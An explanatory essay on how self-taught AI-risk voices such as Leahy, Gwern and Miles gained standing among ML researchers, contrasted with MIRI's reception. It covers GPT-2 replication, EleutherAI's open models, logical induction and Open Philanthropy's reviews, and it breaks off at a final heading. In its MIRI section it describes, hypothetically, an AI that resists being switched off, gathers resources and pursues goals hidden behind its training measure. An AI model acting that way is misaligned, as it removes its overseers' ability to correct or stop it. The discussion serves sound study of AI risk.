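# How self-taught voices on AI risk earned standing among machine learning researchers

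## Who are these outsiders, and what counts as standing among ML researchers?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Some of the people who warn about it are computer science professors or run AI companies. Others have no academic post or doctorate and taught themselves much of what they know. Even so, some machine learning (ML) researchers use or cite these outsiders' work, or at least listen to them. "ML researchers" here means people who publish or do technical work on systems that learn from data.

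Connor Leahy, Gwern Branwen and Rob Miles are three such outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, reached similar conclusions years earlier and met more resistance. All four worry about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Their arguments overlap a good deal, so if ML researchers received the three better than Yudkowsky, the arguments alone probably don't explain it. One possible explanation is that others could see the three's technical competence for themselves. Another is timing, since the three spoke up later, when AI systems were more capable.

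### Four people and the label "self-taught"

In the spring of 2019, Connor Leahy was an undergraduate in computer science at the Technical University of Munich. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) says he had learned everything he knew about machine learning in his free time and spent about 200 hours copying GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI had built but declined to release in full. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a research group on a Discord chat server that set out to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's next model. He co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture in 2022 and led it until 2026, then became US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the extinction risk from superintelligent AI (Wikipedia, *Connor Leahy*).

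It is harder to tell from Leahy's GPT-2 posts how he first came to worry about AI. In the *Addendum* to them, he invited readers to argue him out of his views and promised to say "oops" if they succeeded. Saying "oops" is a stock phrase on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, so Leahy had probably been reading that community's writing, though the evidence is thin.

Gwern Branwen, usually called Gwern, is the pseudonym of an American freelance writer. He enrolled in computer science at the Rochester Institute of Technology, found the Java courses excruciating and dropped the subject, but still graduated. In his *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024) he says he learned far more from editing Wikipedia than from school or college. He was already reading LessWrong and interested in AI risk while he still thought it ludicrous that more computing power could by itself produce intelligence. He changed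 his mind after years of watching neural networks grow. He is best known for his essays on the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple neural networks become generally capable mainly through more computing power, data and size.

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham. Yudkowsky's writings first convinced him to take AI risk seriously, Pour says in *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, a November 2023 podcast episode. Miles first appeared on the YouTube channel Computerphile and then started his own channel, which had 145,000 subscribers by the time of that episode. Asked in 2021 what he does, he told Byford in *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*, "I guess a science communicator".

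Yudkowsky attended neither high school nor college. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, renamed MIRI in 2013. At first he wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible, but within a few years he concluded that one would very likely end badly unless somebody solved alignment first. He is famous for that warning and for the essays on rationality that drew many people to it. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview for a *Scientific American* blog, the science journalist John Horgan found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in Yudkowsky's writing and considered it part of the charm.

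Of the four, only Yudkowsky is entirely self-taught. Leahy taught himself machine learning while studying computer science at university. Gwern has a degree, but not in a relevant subject. "Self-taught" hardly describes Miles, whom the hosts of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk introduced in *There is a good chance this kills everyone* as having a strong computer science background. None of the four has a doctorate or an academic post. Their differences in training matter for the comparison with MIRI, because a researcher who warmed to Miles but not to Yudkowsky could have been responding to Miles's few years of ordinary training, or to the manners and vocabulary that come with it.

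The four also did not all reach their views independently. Yudkowsky persuaded Miles. Gwern read Yudkowsky's forum and, according to *About Gwern*, did work for MIRI in 2012 and 2013. Miles and Gwern were worried about AI before they did the work that made them known, so they were not neutral technicians who discovered the danger while training networks.

### What they were building and writing about

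A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It uses a neural network, which is essentially a very long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that series are the model's parameters. They start out random, so the output is random at first too.

Training means giving the model text, comparing its guess with the token that actually came next, and adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. A probability of 50 percent gives an error of about 0.69, and a probability of 1 percent gives about 4.6. Training lowers the average error over billions of tokens. The parameters' final values are the weights, though people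 often use "parameters" and "weights" interchangeably. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, examine its inner workings or train it further. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, in four sizes. The smallest has 124 million parameters, and the training text came to 40 gigabytes (Riemenschneider 2024, lecture slides *GPT-2 small*). OpenAI held back the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, and released the smaller versions in steps. Meanwhile, a team at Brown University built its own 1.5-billion-parameter version, and Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that such a delay works only if the model is hard to copy. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019.

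GPT-3 followed in 2020, with much the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. It could often pick up a new task from a few examples typed into its input, without further training. OpenAI sold access to the model but kept its weights private, and EleutherAI wanted to provide a similar model with public weights.

### How ML researchers judge work

Degrees play little part in how machine learning researchers judge work. The field publishes mostly at conferences, the biggest being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where reviewers normally don't see authors' names. Most authors also post their papers on arXiv, a free server for manuscripts not yet peer reviewed, and colleagues may build on a paper months before a conference accepts or rejects it. Many also publish their code and model weights so that others can test the work themselves. Benchmarks, which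 are standard sets of scored tasks, let people compare models. Citations come later and show roughly how many researchers found the work worth mentioning.

EleutherAI's description of its own impact is a fair specimen of what counts. It begins with more than 100 million downloads of the group's models and goes on to over 200 papers and a list of the venues that took them. (The totals are the group's own, and they include years of work after Leahy had turned to Conjecture.)

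Leahy had no paper, but his GPT-2 copy fitted these habits well. His claim was easier to check, and to disprove, than most claims from outsiders. He published his code, samples of the output and smaller trained models, and he listed where his version departed from OpenAI's. He also tested the big model and reported in the *Addendum* that it matched the original in most technical details but performed significantly worse.

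Copying GPT-2 well is still not trivial. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) trained models of the same type as GPT-2 and found that OpenAI's seven-year-old weights still followed instructions better than his, even after he fixed a bug in his scoring code.

An essay or a video fits these channels much less well, because it offers no score to compare and nothing to download and run, and conferences have no obvious place for it. When Horgan asked Yudkowsky about runaway self-improvement in AI, Yudkowsky referred readers to what he called an old informal paper of his, which he said was unfortunately probably still the best source. Whatever the paper's merits, an ML researcher would have found few of the usual signs of quality in it.

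### Use, collaboration and a hearing

Standing is recognition by ML researchers that shows in what they do. They may use a person's work, or they may collaborate with the person or offer them a job. They may also give the person a hearing on risk, which means reading or listening attentively, whether or not they come to agree. Each of these can occur without the others, though people tend to conflate them.

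Use is the easiest form of standing to count, and it reveals the least about researchers' views on risk. Thomas measures his models against OpenAI's weights, but that doesn't show whether he shares the fear that made OpenAI withhold them in 2019. EleutherAI's 100 million downloads don't show what the people behind them think about risk either. Some of those people must have heard of Leahy's views on extinction, but a researcher can run a model for years without knowing who founded the group that made it.

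Collaboration takes more commitment, but it matters who the partner is. Miles has helped MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge explain their work. All three were already worried about AI, so their trust in him is weak evidence of standing among ML researchers at large. His podcast version of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, is somewhat better evidence, because he made it with Rohin Shah, who has a doctorate in AI from Berkeley.

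Gwern is the clearest case of someone who has readers in machine learning but no job in it. His list of past clients includes MIRI, the charity evaluator GiveWell, *Wired* and the FBI, but no AI company. He thinks he could have been an AI researcher, but he told Patel that topics such as darknet markets and behavioural genetics "don't exactly scream 'great hire.'"

Google's loan of specialised AI chips to Leahy is better not counted as recognition. The programme asked for no formal qualifications, for which he was grateful, and he had never used the chips or this kind of model before, so Google was being generous to a stranger rather than rewarding his record. The loan included a large cluster that he used for about a week. He spent 600 to 800 euros of his own money on preparing data and running tests, but the computing power, which was the expensive part, was free. Without it, he could not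 have shown that he was able to train a model of that size.

A hearing is the hardest kind of standing to observe. EEWorld, a Chinese electronics site, reported that several senior OpenAI researchers contacted Leahy after he announced his copy, which is striking for an undergraduate. Miles was the launch speaker for a series of AI safety meetups in Cambridge, according to the *Engineering Safe AI* entry in the university's talks calendar. That is also a hearing, but people who register for an AI safety meetup are presumably half-interested already, and we would learn more from the people who stayed away.

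Gwern's theory of how to get heard relies on a pseudonym more than on credentials. He says a pseudonym's most underrated benefit is that strangers can't categorize the writer in advance, so they have to read at least a little before dismissing the work. Anonymous review at conferences rests on a similar idea. The pseudonym probably helps Gwern less in this way now that it has a reputation of its own.

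Researchers may discount what a person says about catastrophe even if he has every one of these signs. Carry-over is the extent to which standing earned by technical work lends weight to the same person's claims about risk, and there is no reason to assume it is large.

### Two kinds of expertise

In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans proposed a distinction that helps to sort the four, and they developed it in their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work and add to it. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it, without being able to do it oneself. People acquire it by spending a long time with practitioners, and it goes well beyond what a keen reader of popular science has.

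Collins tried this on himself. He had spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves, and in a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions. Nine physicists in the field read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell which came from the sociologist, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

Leahy showed contributory expertise. OpenAI had not published its training code, so he had to guess at missing details, such as how to join separate texts together. He also had to work around limits of his own, including memory. Adam, the usual method for adjusting a model's parameters, stores two extra numbers for each parameter, or about three billion for a model of this size. These did not fit on his chips, so he switched to Adafactor, which uses less memory. An ML researcher reading his account would recognise this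 ordinary engineering as the kind of work they do themselves.

Gwern is a mixed case. In 2018 he finished building a deep learning workstation from roughly $3,800 of parts, and he used it to prepare image datasets and train networks that draw anime faces. This was contributory work, though on an unusual subject. His scaling essays rest mostly on reading and show a high level of interactional expertise. He had more trouble with formal material, and he notes on his site that he abandoned an online course in probabilistic graphical models because he couldn't handle it.

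Miles's expertise is interactional, and he doesn't pretend otherwise. In his conversation with Byford, he talks easily about why it is hard to infer people's values from their behavior and why learned systems have trouble when the world stops resembling their training data. When Byford asks about the newest research, Miles names several approaches but declines to go into detail, because he hasn't read the papers recently and would probably get it wrong. Talking well with specialists depends largely on knowing the limits of one's competence, and specialists notice when someone doesn't know them.

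On this account expertise is specific to a field, which weakens Leahy's standing as much as it supports it. Being able to train a language model does not show that someone can forecast what a much stronger one would do to the world, and no one has a track record at such forecasts. A sceptical researcher can consistently respect his engineering and disregard his predictions.

Yudkowsky is harder to classify. He told Horgan that at some parties he introduces himself as a decision theorist, someone who studies what it means to choose rationally. He contributed to decision theory and did more than almost anyone to start alignment theory, so he has contributory expertise in alignment theory by Collins and Evans's definition. But he did not train systems and report how they performed, which is how machine learning researchers showed expertise in their own field. How much his expertise counted with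 them therefore depended on whether they accepted alignment theory as a field in which someone could be an expert.

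## What did ML researchers make of MIRI?

MIRI spent its first decade or so mostly explaining AI risk. Its staff wrote for the public, talked to influential people and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. They turned to full-time technical research only in 2013, according to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later paid for much of that research. ML researchers therefore encountered MIRI's arguments before its mathematics. The mathematics was real, but most of those whose reactions are on record saw little value in it.

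### From goal-directed AI to idealised agents

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares opened MIRI's research agenda by observing that humans shape the world through intelligence rather than strength or speed (*MIRI posts its technical research agenda* reproduces the introduction). They argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could shape the world more than they do. Almost any goal would be easier for it to achieve if it stayed switched on and gathered resources, and people could get in the way of both. MIRI concluded that developers need to know how to give such a machine the right goal before they build it.

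Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, compares AI training to evolution. Evolution selected for genes that spread, but the brains it produced pursue things that used to go along with spreading genes, so people now enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Developers who train neural networks by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting parameters, might likewise end up with a system that does well on its training measure while internally aiming at something else.

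MIRI responded with thought experiments rather than studies of the networks of the day. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares, then its executive director, describes the method as imagining how to design an aligned AI with, say, a computer the size of Jupiter, and looking for obstacles that nobody knows how to overcome even in principle. One obstacle is that an AI with a goal has a reason to stop people from pressing its off switch, and making it indifferent to the switch is an open problem. Another is that an AI that rewrites its own code would try to prove that its successor reasons soundly, but Gödel's theorems show that a formal system of the relevant kind can't prove its own consistency.

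MIRI called this research agenda Agent Foundations. Soares calls its purpose "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He admits that MIRI's strategy doesn't make much sense without that idea.

### Logical induction

The result that did most for MIRI's reputation was about uncertainty in mathematics. Someone who doesn't know whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 can find out by calculating, whereas no amount of thinking will reveal how an unseen coin landed. Standard probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that a perfect reasoner would therefore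 have to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2.

Their solution treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices on a stock market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 10 percent will buy or sell its share for 10 cents. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover settles one sentence after another. The traders are programs that must compute their trades reasonably fast (in polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), defines a logical inductor as a computable process whose prices no such trader can exploit.

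Two examples show why this would produce sensible beliefs. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing sentences of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 7 cents. A trader can buy a share every time. About one in ten will pay a dollar, so the trader makes about 3 cents per share on average, and its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor can't allow this, so unless there is a quick way to predict the digits, its prices for late digits must approach 10 cents, often long before anyone could calculate the digits themselves. Or suppose the price of some conjecture swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader can repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60 without any risk, so the price of every sentence must eventually settle.

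The definition would be useless if nothing satisfied it, so Garrabrant and colleagues also constructed an algorithm that does. On day *n* it combines the first *n* traders on an endless list into a single firm. It caps what each can lose and gives traders further down the list less weight. Then it tries out sets of prices until it finds one at which the firm's trades that day gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Those gains add up to

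$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{8}+\dots \leq 1,$$

so the firm never makes more than a dollar in total. If any single trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too, and it can't.

This is a clever answer to a problem that goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, but a deep learning researcher in 2016 could do almost nothing with it. The algorithm finds its prices by brute force, and it behaves well only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule can give, for every provable sentence, a day by which a logical inductor will be nearly sure of it. They call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Researchers also couldn't use the theorem to predict what a particular neural network would do after a particular amount of training, which is the kind of prediction deep learning researchers want.

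Soares had a fair answer to complaints about speed, which was that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. The existing theories of ideal reasoning were uncomputable, meaning that no program could carry them out even with unlimited time, so he counted a computable method as progress even if it was far too slow to use.

### A job advert from 2003

Many ML researchers never looked at MIRI's mathematics. In 2017 Jeff Kaufman, a programmer active in effective altruism (a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can with their time and money), talked to some of them. He reported in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), posted under the name jefftk, that many didn't know anyone was trying to reduce the risks from superintelligence. Others had heard of the effort and mostly associated it with Yudkowsky, MIRI and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. One disliked Yudkowsky so much that they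 also disliked everything they connected with him, including effective altruism.

This researcher mainly cited a page called "So you want to be a seed AI programmer", which they said was clearly the work of a crank. (A seed AI is a program meant to improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people.) Kaufman admits that he first took the page for a parody. In it, Yudkowsky looks for "True Hackers", expects to work in Java, and is tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", though he would forgive one as youthful recklessness.

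This is still one person's reaction to a page from 2003, when Yudkowsky was 24, and can't show what ML researchers in general thought of MIRI in 2017. When Kaufman asked about the page, Yudkowsky didn't retract it, but he classed it with old papers that a scientist would now write differently. I think Kaufman's general reason for dwelling on the page is more telling: it is much easier to evaluate than Yudkowsky's recent work.

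A busy researcher who can't assess the mathematics will probably judge its authors by something else, in this case an old job advert.

### What Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought

Better evidence comes from 2016, when Open Philanthropy had qualified readers examine MIRI's research unusually closely to help decide how much money to give it. Open Philanthropy asked for MIRI's best recent work and received five results. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, divided up the written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight academics, seven of them computer science professors. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

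The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared all of it to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It made the smaller grant partly because it didn't fully trust its own assessment, and partly because MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail when very few others paid attention to it.

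The individual comments, which Open Philanthropy published as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), show more clearly what bothered people. An outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence", a forerunner of logical induction, objected that its algorithm took double-exponential time. The reviewer also objected that nobody who had to decide soon could tell how far off its probabilities were. After glancing at a few other MIRI papers, the reviewer had much the same reaction to them, and wrote that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities".

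One of the advisers thought that studying a real system, such as the Go program AlphaGo, would easily produce stronger results. The adviser's example of good research was double Q-learning, a newer version of Q-learning, which is a popular way of training a system by reward. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good its options are. Double Q-learning corrects this, and it also improved the performance of deep networks. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but he expected the ML community to do it anyway and thought MIRI would add more by working on what others neglected. That is a sensible way to divide labour, but it meant that MIRI chose problems ML researchers didn't recognise as theirs.

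The best-received paper was the one by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about HOL, a logic for checking proofs by computer. They built software that lets HOL reason, within limits, about its own proofs. The outside reviewer called this an important milestone, though Soares had given the paper only a 10 percent chance of a "good" from outside reviewers. The working code may have helped, since one adviser remarked that many people won't take you seriously without an implementation. But the paper also had advantages that MIRI's other work lacked, because the reviewer evidently knew proof-checking software very well and Kumar was already a major contributor to HOL. Even the adviser who thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of was "really unexcited about this as safety research".

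Open Philanthropy also worried about MIRI's staff, who had very little hands-on experience with machine learning, apart from one recent hire. It believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. Kaufman's researcher fits that description well, though one case can't show how common such reactions were.

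The fifth result, logical induction, was still unpublished and MIRI had asked for confidentiality, so no outside reviewer saw it. Only Dewey and Paul Christiano, the adviser most sympathetic to MIRI, reviewed it. After the paper came out, a machine learning researcher whom the field generally regarded as outstanding gave it a very positive review. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives that review as the main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. MIRI also pointed to the paper when it announced the grant in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017).

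This review is the strongest evidence that MIRI's kind of work could impress an ML researcher. But it is only one review, from someone already interested in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy gave more partly because it had made other grants in the area and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research, but the review made it more confident that the research had at least "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

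### Going private, then going public

A year later MIRI made its work much harder to review. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) told supporters that MIRI would now keep new results private by default. It probably did so partly for fear of helping the wrong people. Anna Salamon, a board member whom Soares quotes in the *2018 Update*, said MIRI had taken care to check that logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it.

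The research that MIRI now kept to itself was closer to what ML researchers do than its earlier work had been. Soares said that the new projects involved building software to test ideas, and he wanted to hire engineers as well as mathematicians. One aim was an entirely new foundation for optimisation, an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand and align from the start. He warned that the algorithms wouldn't be classifying images any time soon, and that for now progress had to be judged mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. He guessed that most people outside MIRI would not find the work of practical interest, and because the technical details were private, they could not check whether they were wrong.

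MIRI later gave up on solving the alignment problem in time through research alone and turned to policy and public outreach. A supporter who commented on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) welcomed the change because alignment research seemed unlikely to keep up with AI, but wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge would be good at outreach. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. The title roughly states the thesis, with "it" meaning superintelligence built by anything like present methods.

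Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also does machine learning research, called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the most important book of the decade. His praise is weak evidence that the field had changed its mind, because he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has worked on AI risk since 2014. Like Yudkowsky's essays, the book gives ML researchers nothing to test.

### Does Yudkowsky need to understand deep learning?

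People still argue over whether Yudkowsky is competent in deep learning. His critics say he has had many years to learn the subject, and that someone so confident about where it leads should be able to make a clear technical case in its own terms. They also hold his early projects against him, because he favoured approaches to AI based on logic and probability, which didn't produce the systems people now worry about. His defenders answer that he never claimed neural networks couldn't work, only that they would be extremely dangerous if they did.

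Both MIRI's defenders and its critics cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shares the concern about extinction. The defenders say his concern shows that eminent researchers don't dismiss Yudkowsky. The critics reply that Hinton can agree with Yudkowsky about the danger without vouching for his technical knowledge, which seems right. The dispute continues partly because Yudkowsky, unlike Leahy, has no comparable model of his own to point to when people doubt his skill.

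MIRI's best reply is that academic approval isn't a test of what matters. Yudkowsky argued this in an email, excerpts of which Open Philanthropy saw before the 2016 reviews. He wrote that where MIRI's proofs look hard, MIRI is "flailing around" in a subject it doesn't yet understand. He thought the ideas that eventually make AI safe would probably be simple, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with those ideas too. In his view, most of the benefit comes from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they are unsolved.

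A professor can check whether a proof is correct and estimate how hard it was to find, but neither shows whether a superintelligence would be controllable. Reviewing five papers couldn't settle the two questions on which Soares thought MIRI and the advisers really disagreed: how hard it is to align an AI whose reasoning nobody understands in a principled way, and whether basic research can change what kind of AI people build first.

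The reply also protects bad research. If difficult results are a sign of confusion and good ones look obvious, an outsider can't tell whether MIRI is succeeding. Soares partly conceded this in 2016, when he wrote that mathematical intuitions are really difficult to pass on and hoped that a track record would eventually allow more objective judgement. Two years later MIRI stopped publishing by default, so outsiders could no longer see much of its track record.

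MIRI's defenders add that respected researchers disagree about the risk, so a sceptic can't simply defer to the field. They also find the disagreement itself worrying. Nuclear physicists don't disagree wildly about what will happen inside a reactor, because they understand reactors. If AI researchers can't agree on whether their product might kill everyone, they presumably don't understand it. This is a good argument for caution, but it supports MIRI less, because researchers' ignorance of their own systems doesn't show that anyone else understands them better.

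Like Leahy, MIRI offered technical work and not only arguments. Logical induction and the HOL paper both took real ability. The outside reviewer of the HOL paper guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. That is high praise, but it also suggests that few people could have used the result or checked it properly, and most of them were probably not ML researchers.

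## How did Connor Leahy earn a hearing by building open models, and did it last?

Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was much easier to check than MIRI's proofs. On 6 June 2019 he announced that he had trained a model the size of OpenAI's largest and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. On 13 June he published scores showing that it was far worse than the original, and said he would not release it after all. By then people at both OpenAI and MIRI had talked to him. A year later he co-founded EleutherAI, which built models that worked.

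### A bad copy of GPT-2

In the *Addendum* Leahy compared the two models on three standard collections of text. The usual score for this is perplexity, which turns the training error into a more intuitive number. If a model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

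| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (guessing a passage's last word) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

On the LAMBADA benchmark, Leahy's copy of GPT-2 typically gave the right answer about a thirteenth of the probability that the original did. Leahy thought his model was less dangerous than even OpenAI's smallest, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. He had believed otherwise because of what he called rookie mistakes. He had let test text into the training data, which makes a model look better than it is, and used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand.

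Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research. He found Leahy modest about the project. Leahy told him that OpenAI's published code was about 80 percent of what he needed, and that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same. The main obstacle was computing power, which Google had lent him. Shevlane puts its cost at 25,000 to 50,000 dollars.

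The clearest praise came from Rowan Zellers, who had just led the work on Grover, a model much like GPT-2 that could write and detect fake news. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right. He thought Leahy had trained the copy on too little data, probably without some important optimisation settings, and could have done far better with another month and more money. Zellers was well placed to judge, but he also thought OpenAI was wrong to keep its larger models from researchers. He shared Leahy's post because OpenAI's policy looked pointless if even an undergraduate could get round it.

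### Why OpenAI and MIRI talked to him

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his plan. By the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, its head of policy, and Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, two of GPT-2's designers. He had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and he was surprised to find people much like himself. Clark patiently explained how propagandists might use such a model, with Russian disinformation as an example. Leahy came away less sure of himself but still inclined to release the model.

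OpenAI's staff probably called Leahy more because of what he might do with his model than because of how skilfully he had made it. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the Brown University students who also copied GPT-2 that summer, built a much better model than his, and it scored only slightly worse than the original. But when they emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice, Shevlane reports, they got no reply. They were asking for help, whereas Leahy had set a date for undoing OpenAI's policy. He still had to be competent enough for the threat to be credible, and at the time of the call nobody had yet shown that his model was bad.

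Leahy's next call was with Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, who later confirmed that they wouldn't have talked if Leahy hadn't gone public. Leahy already greatly admired MIRI's work. So, like Gwern and Miles, he had some of his worries about AI before he built the things that made him known.

Shlegeris conceded that releasing the model would do little direct harm, because making it easier to produce babbling text was a small danger compared with the far more powerful systems he expected later. He cared about how AI researchers would behave by the time those systems arrived. He argued that if colleagues ridiculed a lab for taking its time, or rushed to publish whatever it held back, labs would release systems before they knew whether they were safe. OpenAI had taken its time over GPT-2, perhaps unnecessarily, and Leahy would weaken that habit if he released his model.

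Leahy changed his mind at once. He didn't want to become the famous first person to break the norm, and he told Shevlane that "in a way I was part of the problem."

A MIRI researcher with no language model to show persuaded Leahy to withhold the one he had just trained, after the people who built GPT-2 had failed to. MIRI's arguments therefore had some influence before people with working models repeated them. But this was an unusually easy case. Leahy already admired MIRI, and he gave up little by withholding a model that didn't work. When a commenter called the decision symbolic, he agreed.

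Leahy's refusal to release his larger model didn't last long. He had already published a smaller one that was, according to *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, slightly larger than anything OpenAI had released at that point. He later made the larger model available too. A copy of his project page at Ecosyste.ms shows his earlier refusal crossed out, apparently because OpenAI had by then published the original.

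### EleutherAI's models

GPT-3 came out in mid-2020. That July, on the programmer Shawn Presser's Discord server, Leahy read a paper that almost made training even larger models seem possible, and he brought up the idea. Leo Gao replied that they should do it "unironically", and the two of them started EleutherAI with the programmer Sid Black. Leahy's failed attempt to copy GPT-2 had left him with an enormous amount of free computing power on Google's chips, which helped make the group's successful models possible.

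In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the first members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join the server, read nearly all of the discussion and offer to help. Some people with little background in computer science became core contributors or led projects within weeks. Others lost interest and didn't deliver what they had promised, a common problem with volunteers.

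The group first needed text, since OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data. Much of the obvious source, a huge archive of web pages called Common Crawl, was junk, so members spent months assembling a better collection, which they called the Pile. They posted a paper about it online on New Year's Day 2021. The Pile holds about 800 gigabytes of text from varied sources, twenty times as much as GPT-2's training set.

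To use Google's chips, members had to work with Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure library for splitting a model across many chips. EleutherAI (2021), in a history of its first year, recalls this mainly as misery. When Gwern turned up on the server, Sid Black greeted him with "Welcome to the tensorflow mesh wastelands". The members still managed to train two models on the Pile, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, which they named GPT-Neo. They thought of these as practice for something much bigger and left them on their hard drives for months. They published the weights on 21 March 2021 and were surprised by the demand. By that July, users had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times.

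GPT-J followed in June 2021, with 6 billion parameters. Ben Wang used new, much simpler code for it. He said the model performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and as Curie, one of the models OpenAI sold access to. The full GPT-3 was still 29 times larger than GPT-J.

The day after the Pile paper appeared, EleutherAI announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud company. CoreWeave would lend it enough graphics chips to train a model on GPT-3's scale. In return, EleutherAI would publicly thank CoreWeave, try to shrink the model to make it easier to run, and publish the weights. Neither side would pay the other. A worldwide chip shortage then disrupted the plan, and EleutherAI never built the full-sized model. Its biggest, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022 with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

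Still, according to Phang and colleagues, each of these models was the largest public English-language model of its kind when it appeared. They exclude an 11-billion-parameter version of Megatron-LM because it performed worse than much smaller models. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest public English-language model of any kind.

EleutherAI built its 2023 Pythia models for a different purpose, to help researchers study how models learn. It trained 16 of them, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, and saved 154 snapshots of each during training. Researchers can use the snapshots to find out when a model picked up an ability and which texts it had seen by then. For many research questions, this is more useful than a bigger model.

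The download counts don't show who was downloading, but there is better evidence that other researchers used this work. Meta trained both OPT, its counterpart to GPT-3, and its first LLaMA models partly on text from the Pile. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, directly edited the weights of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B to change thousands of facts the models had learned. Very few people outside OpenAI could have done that to GPT-3. EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, a program for running many benchmarks on a language model, may have spread even further, and EleutherAI calls it the standard tool for measuring open models.

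### Leahy's share of the work

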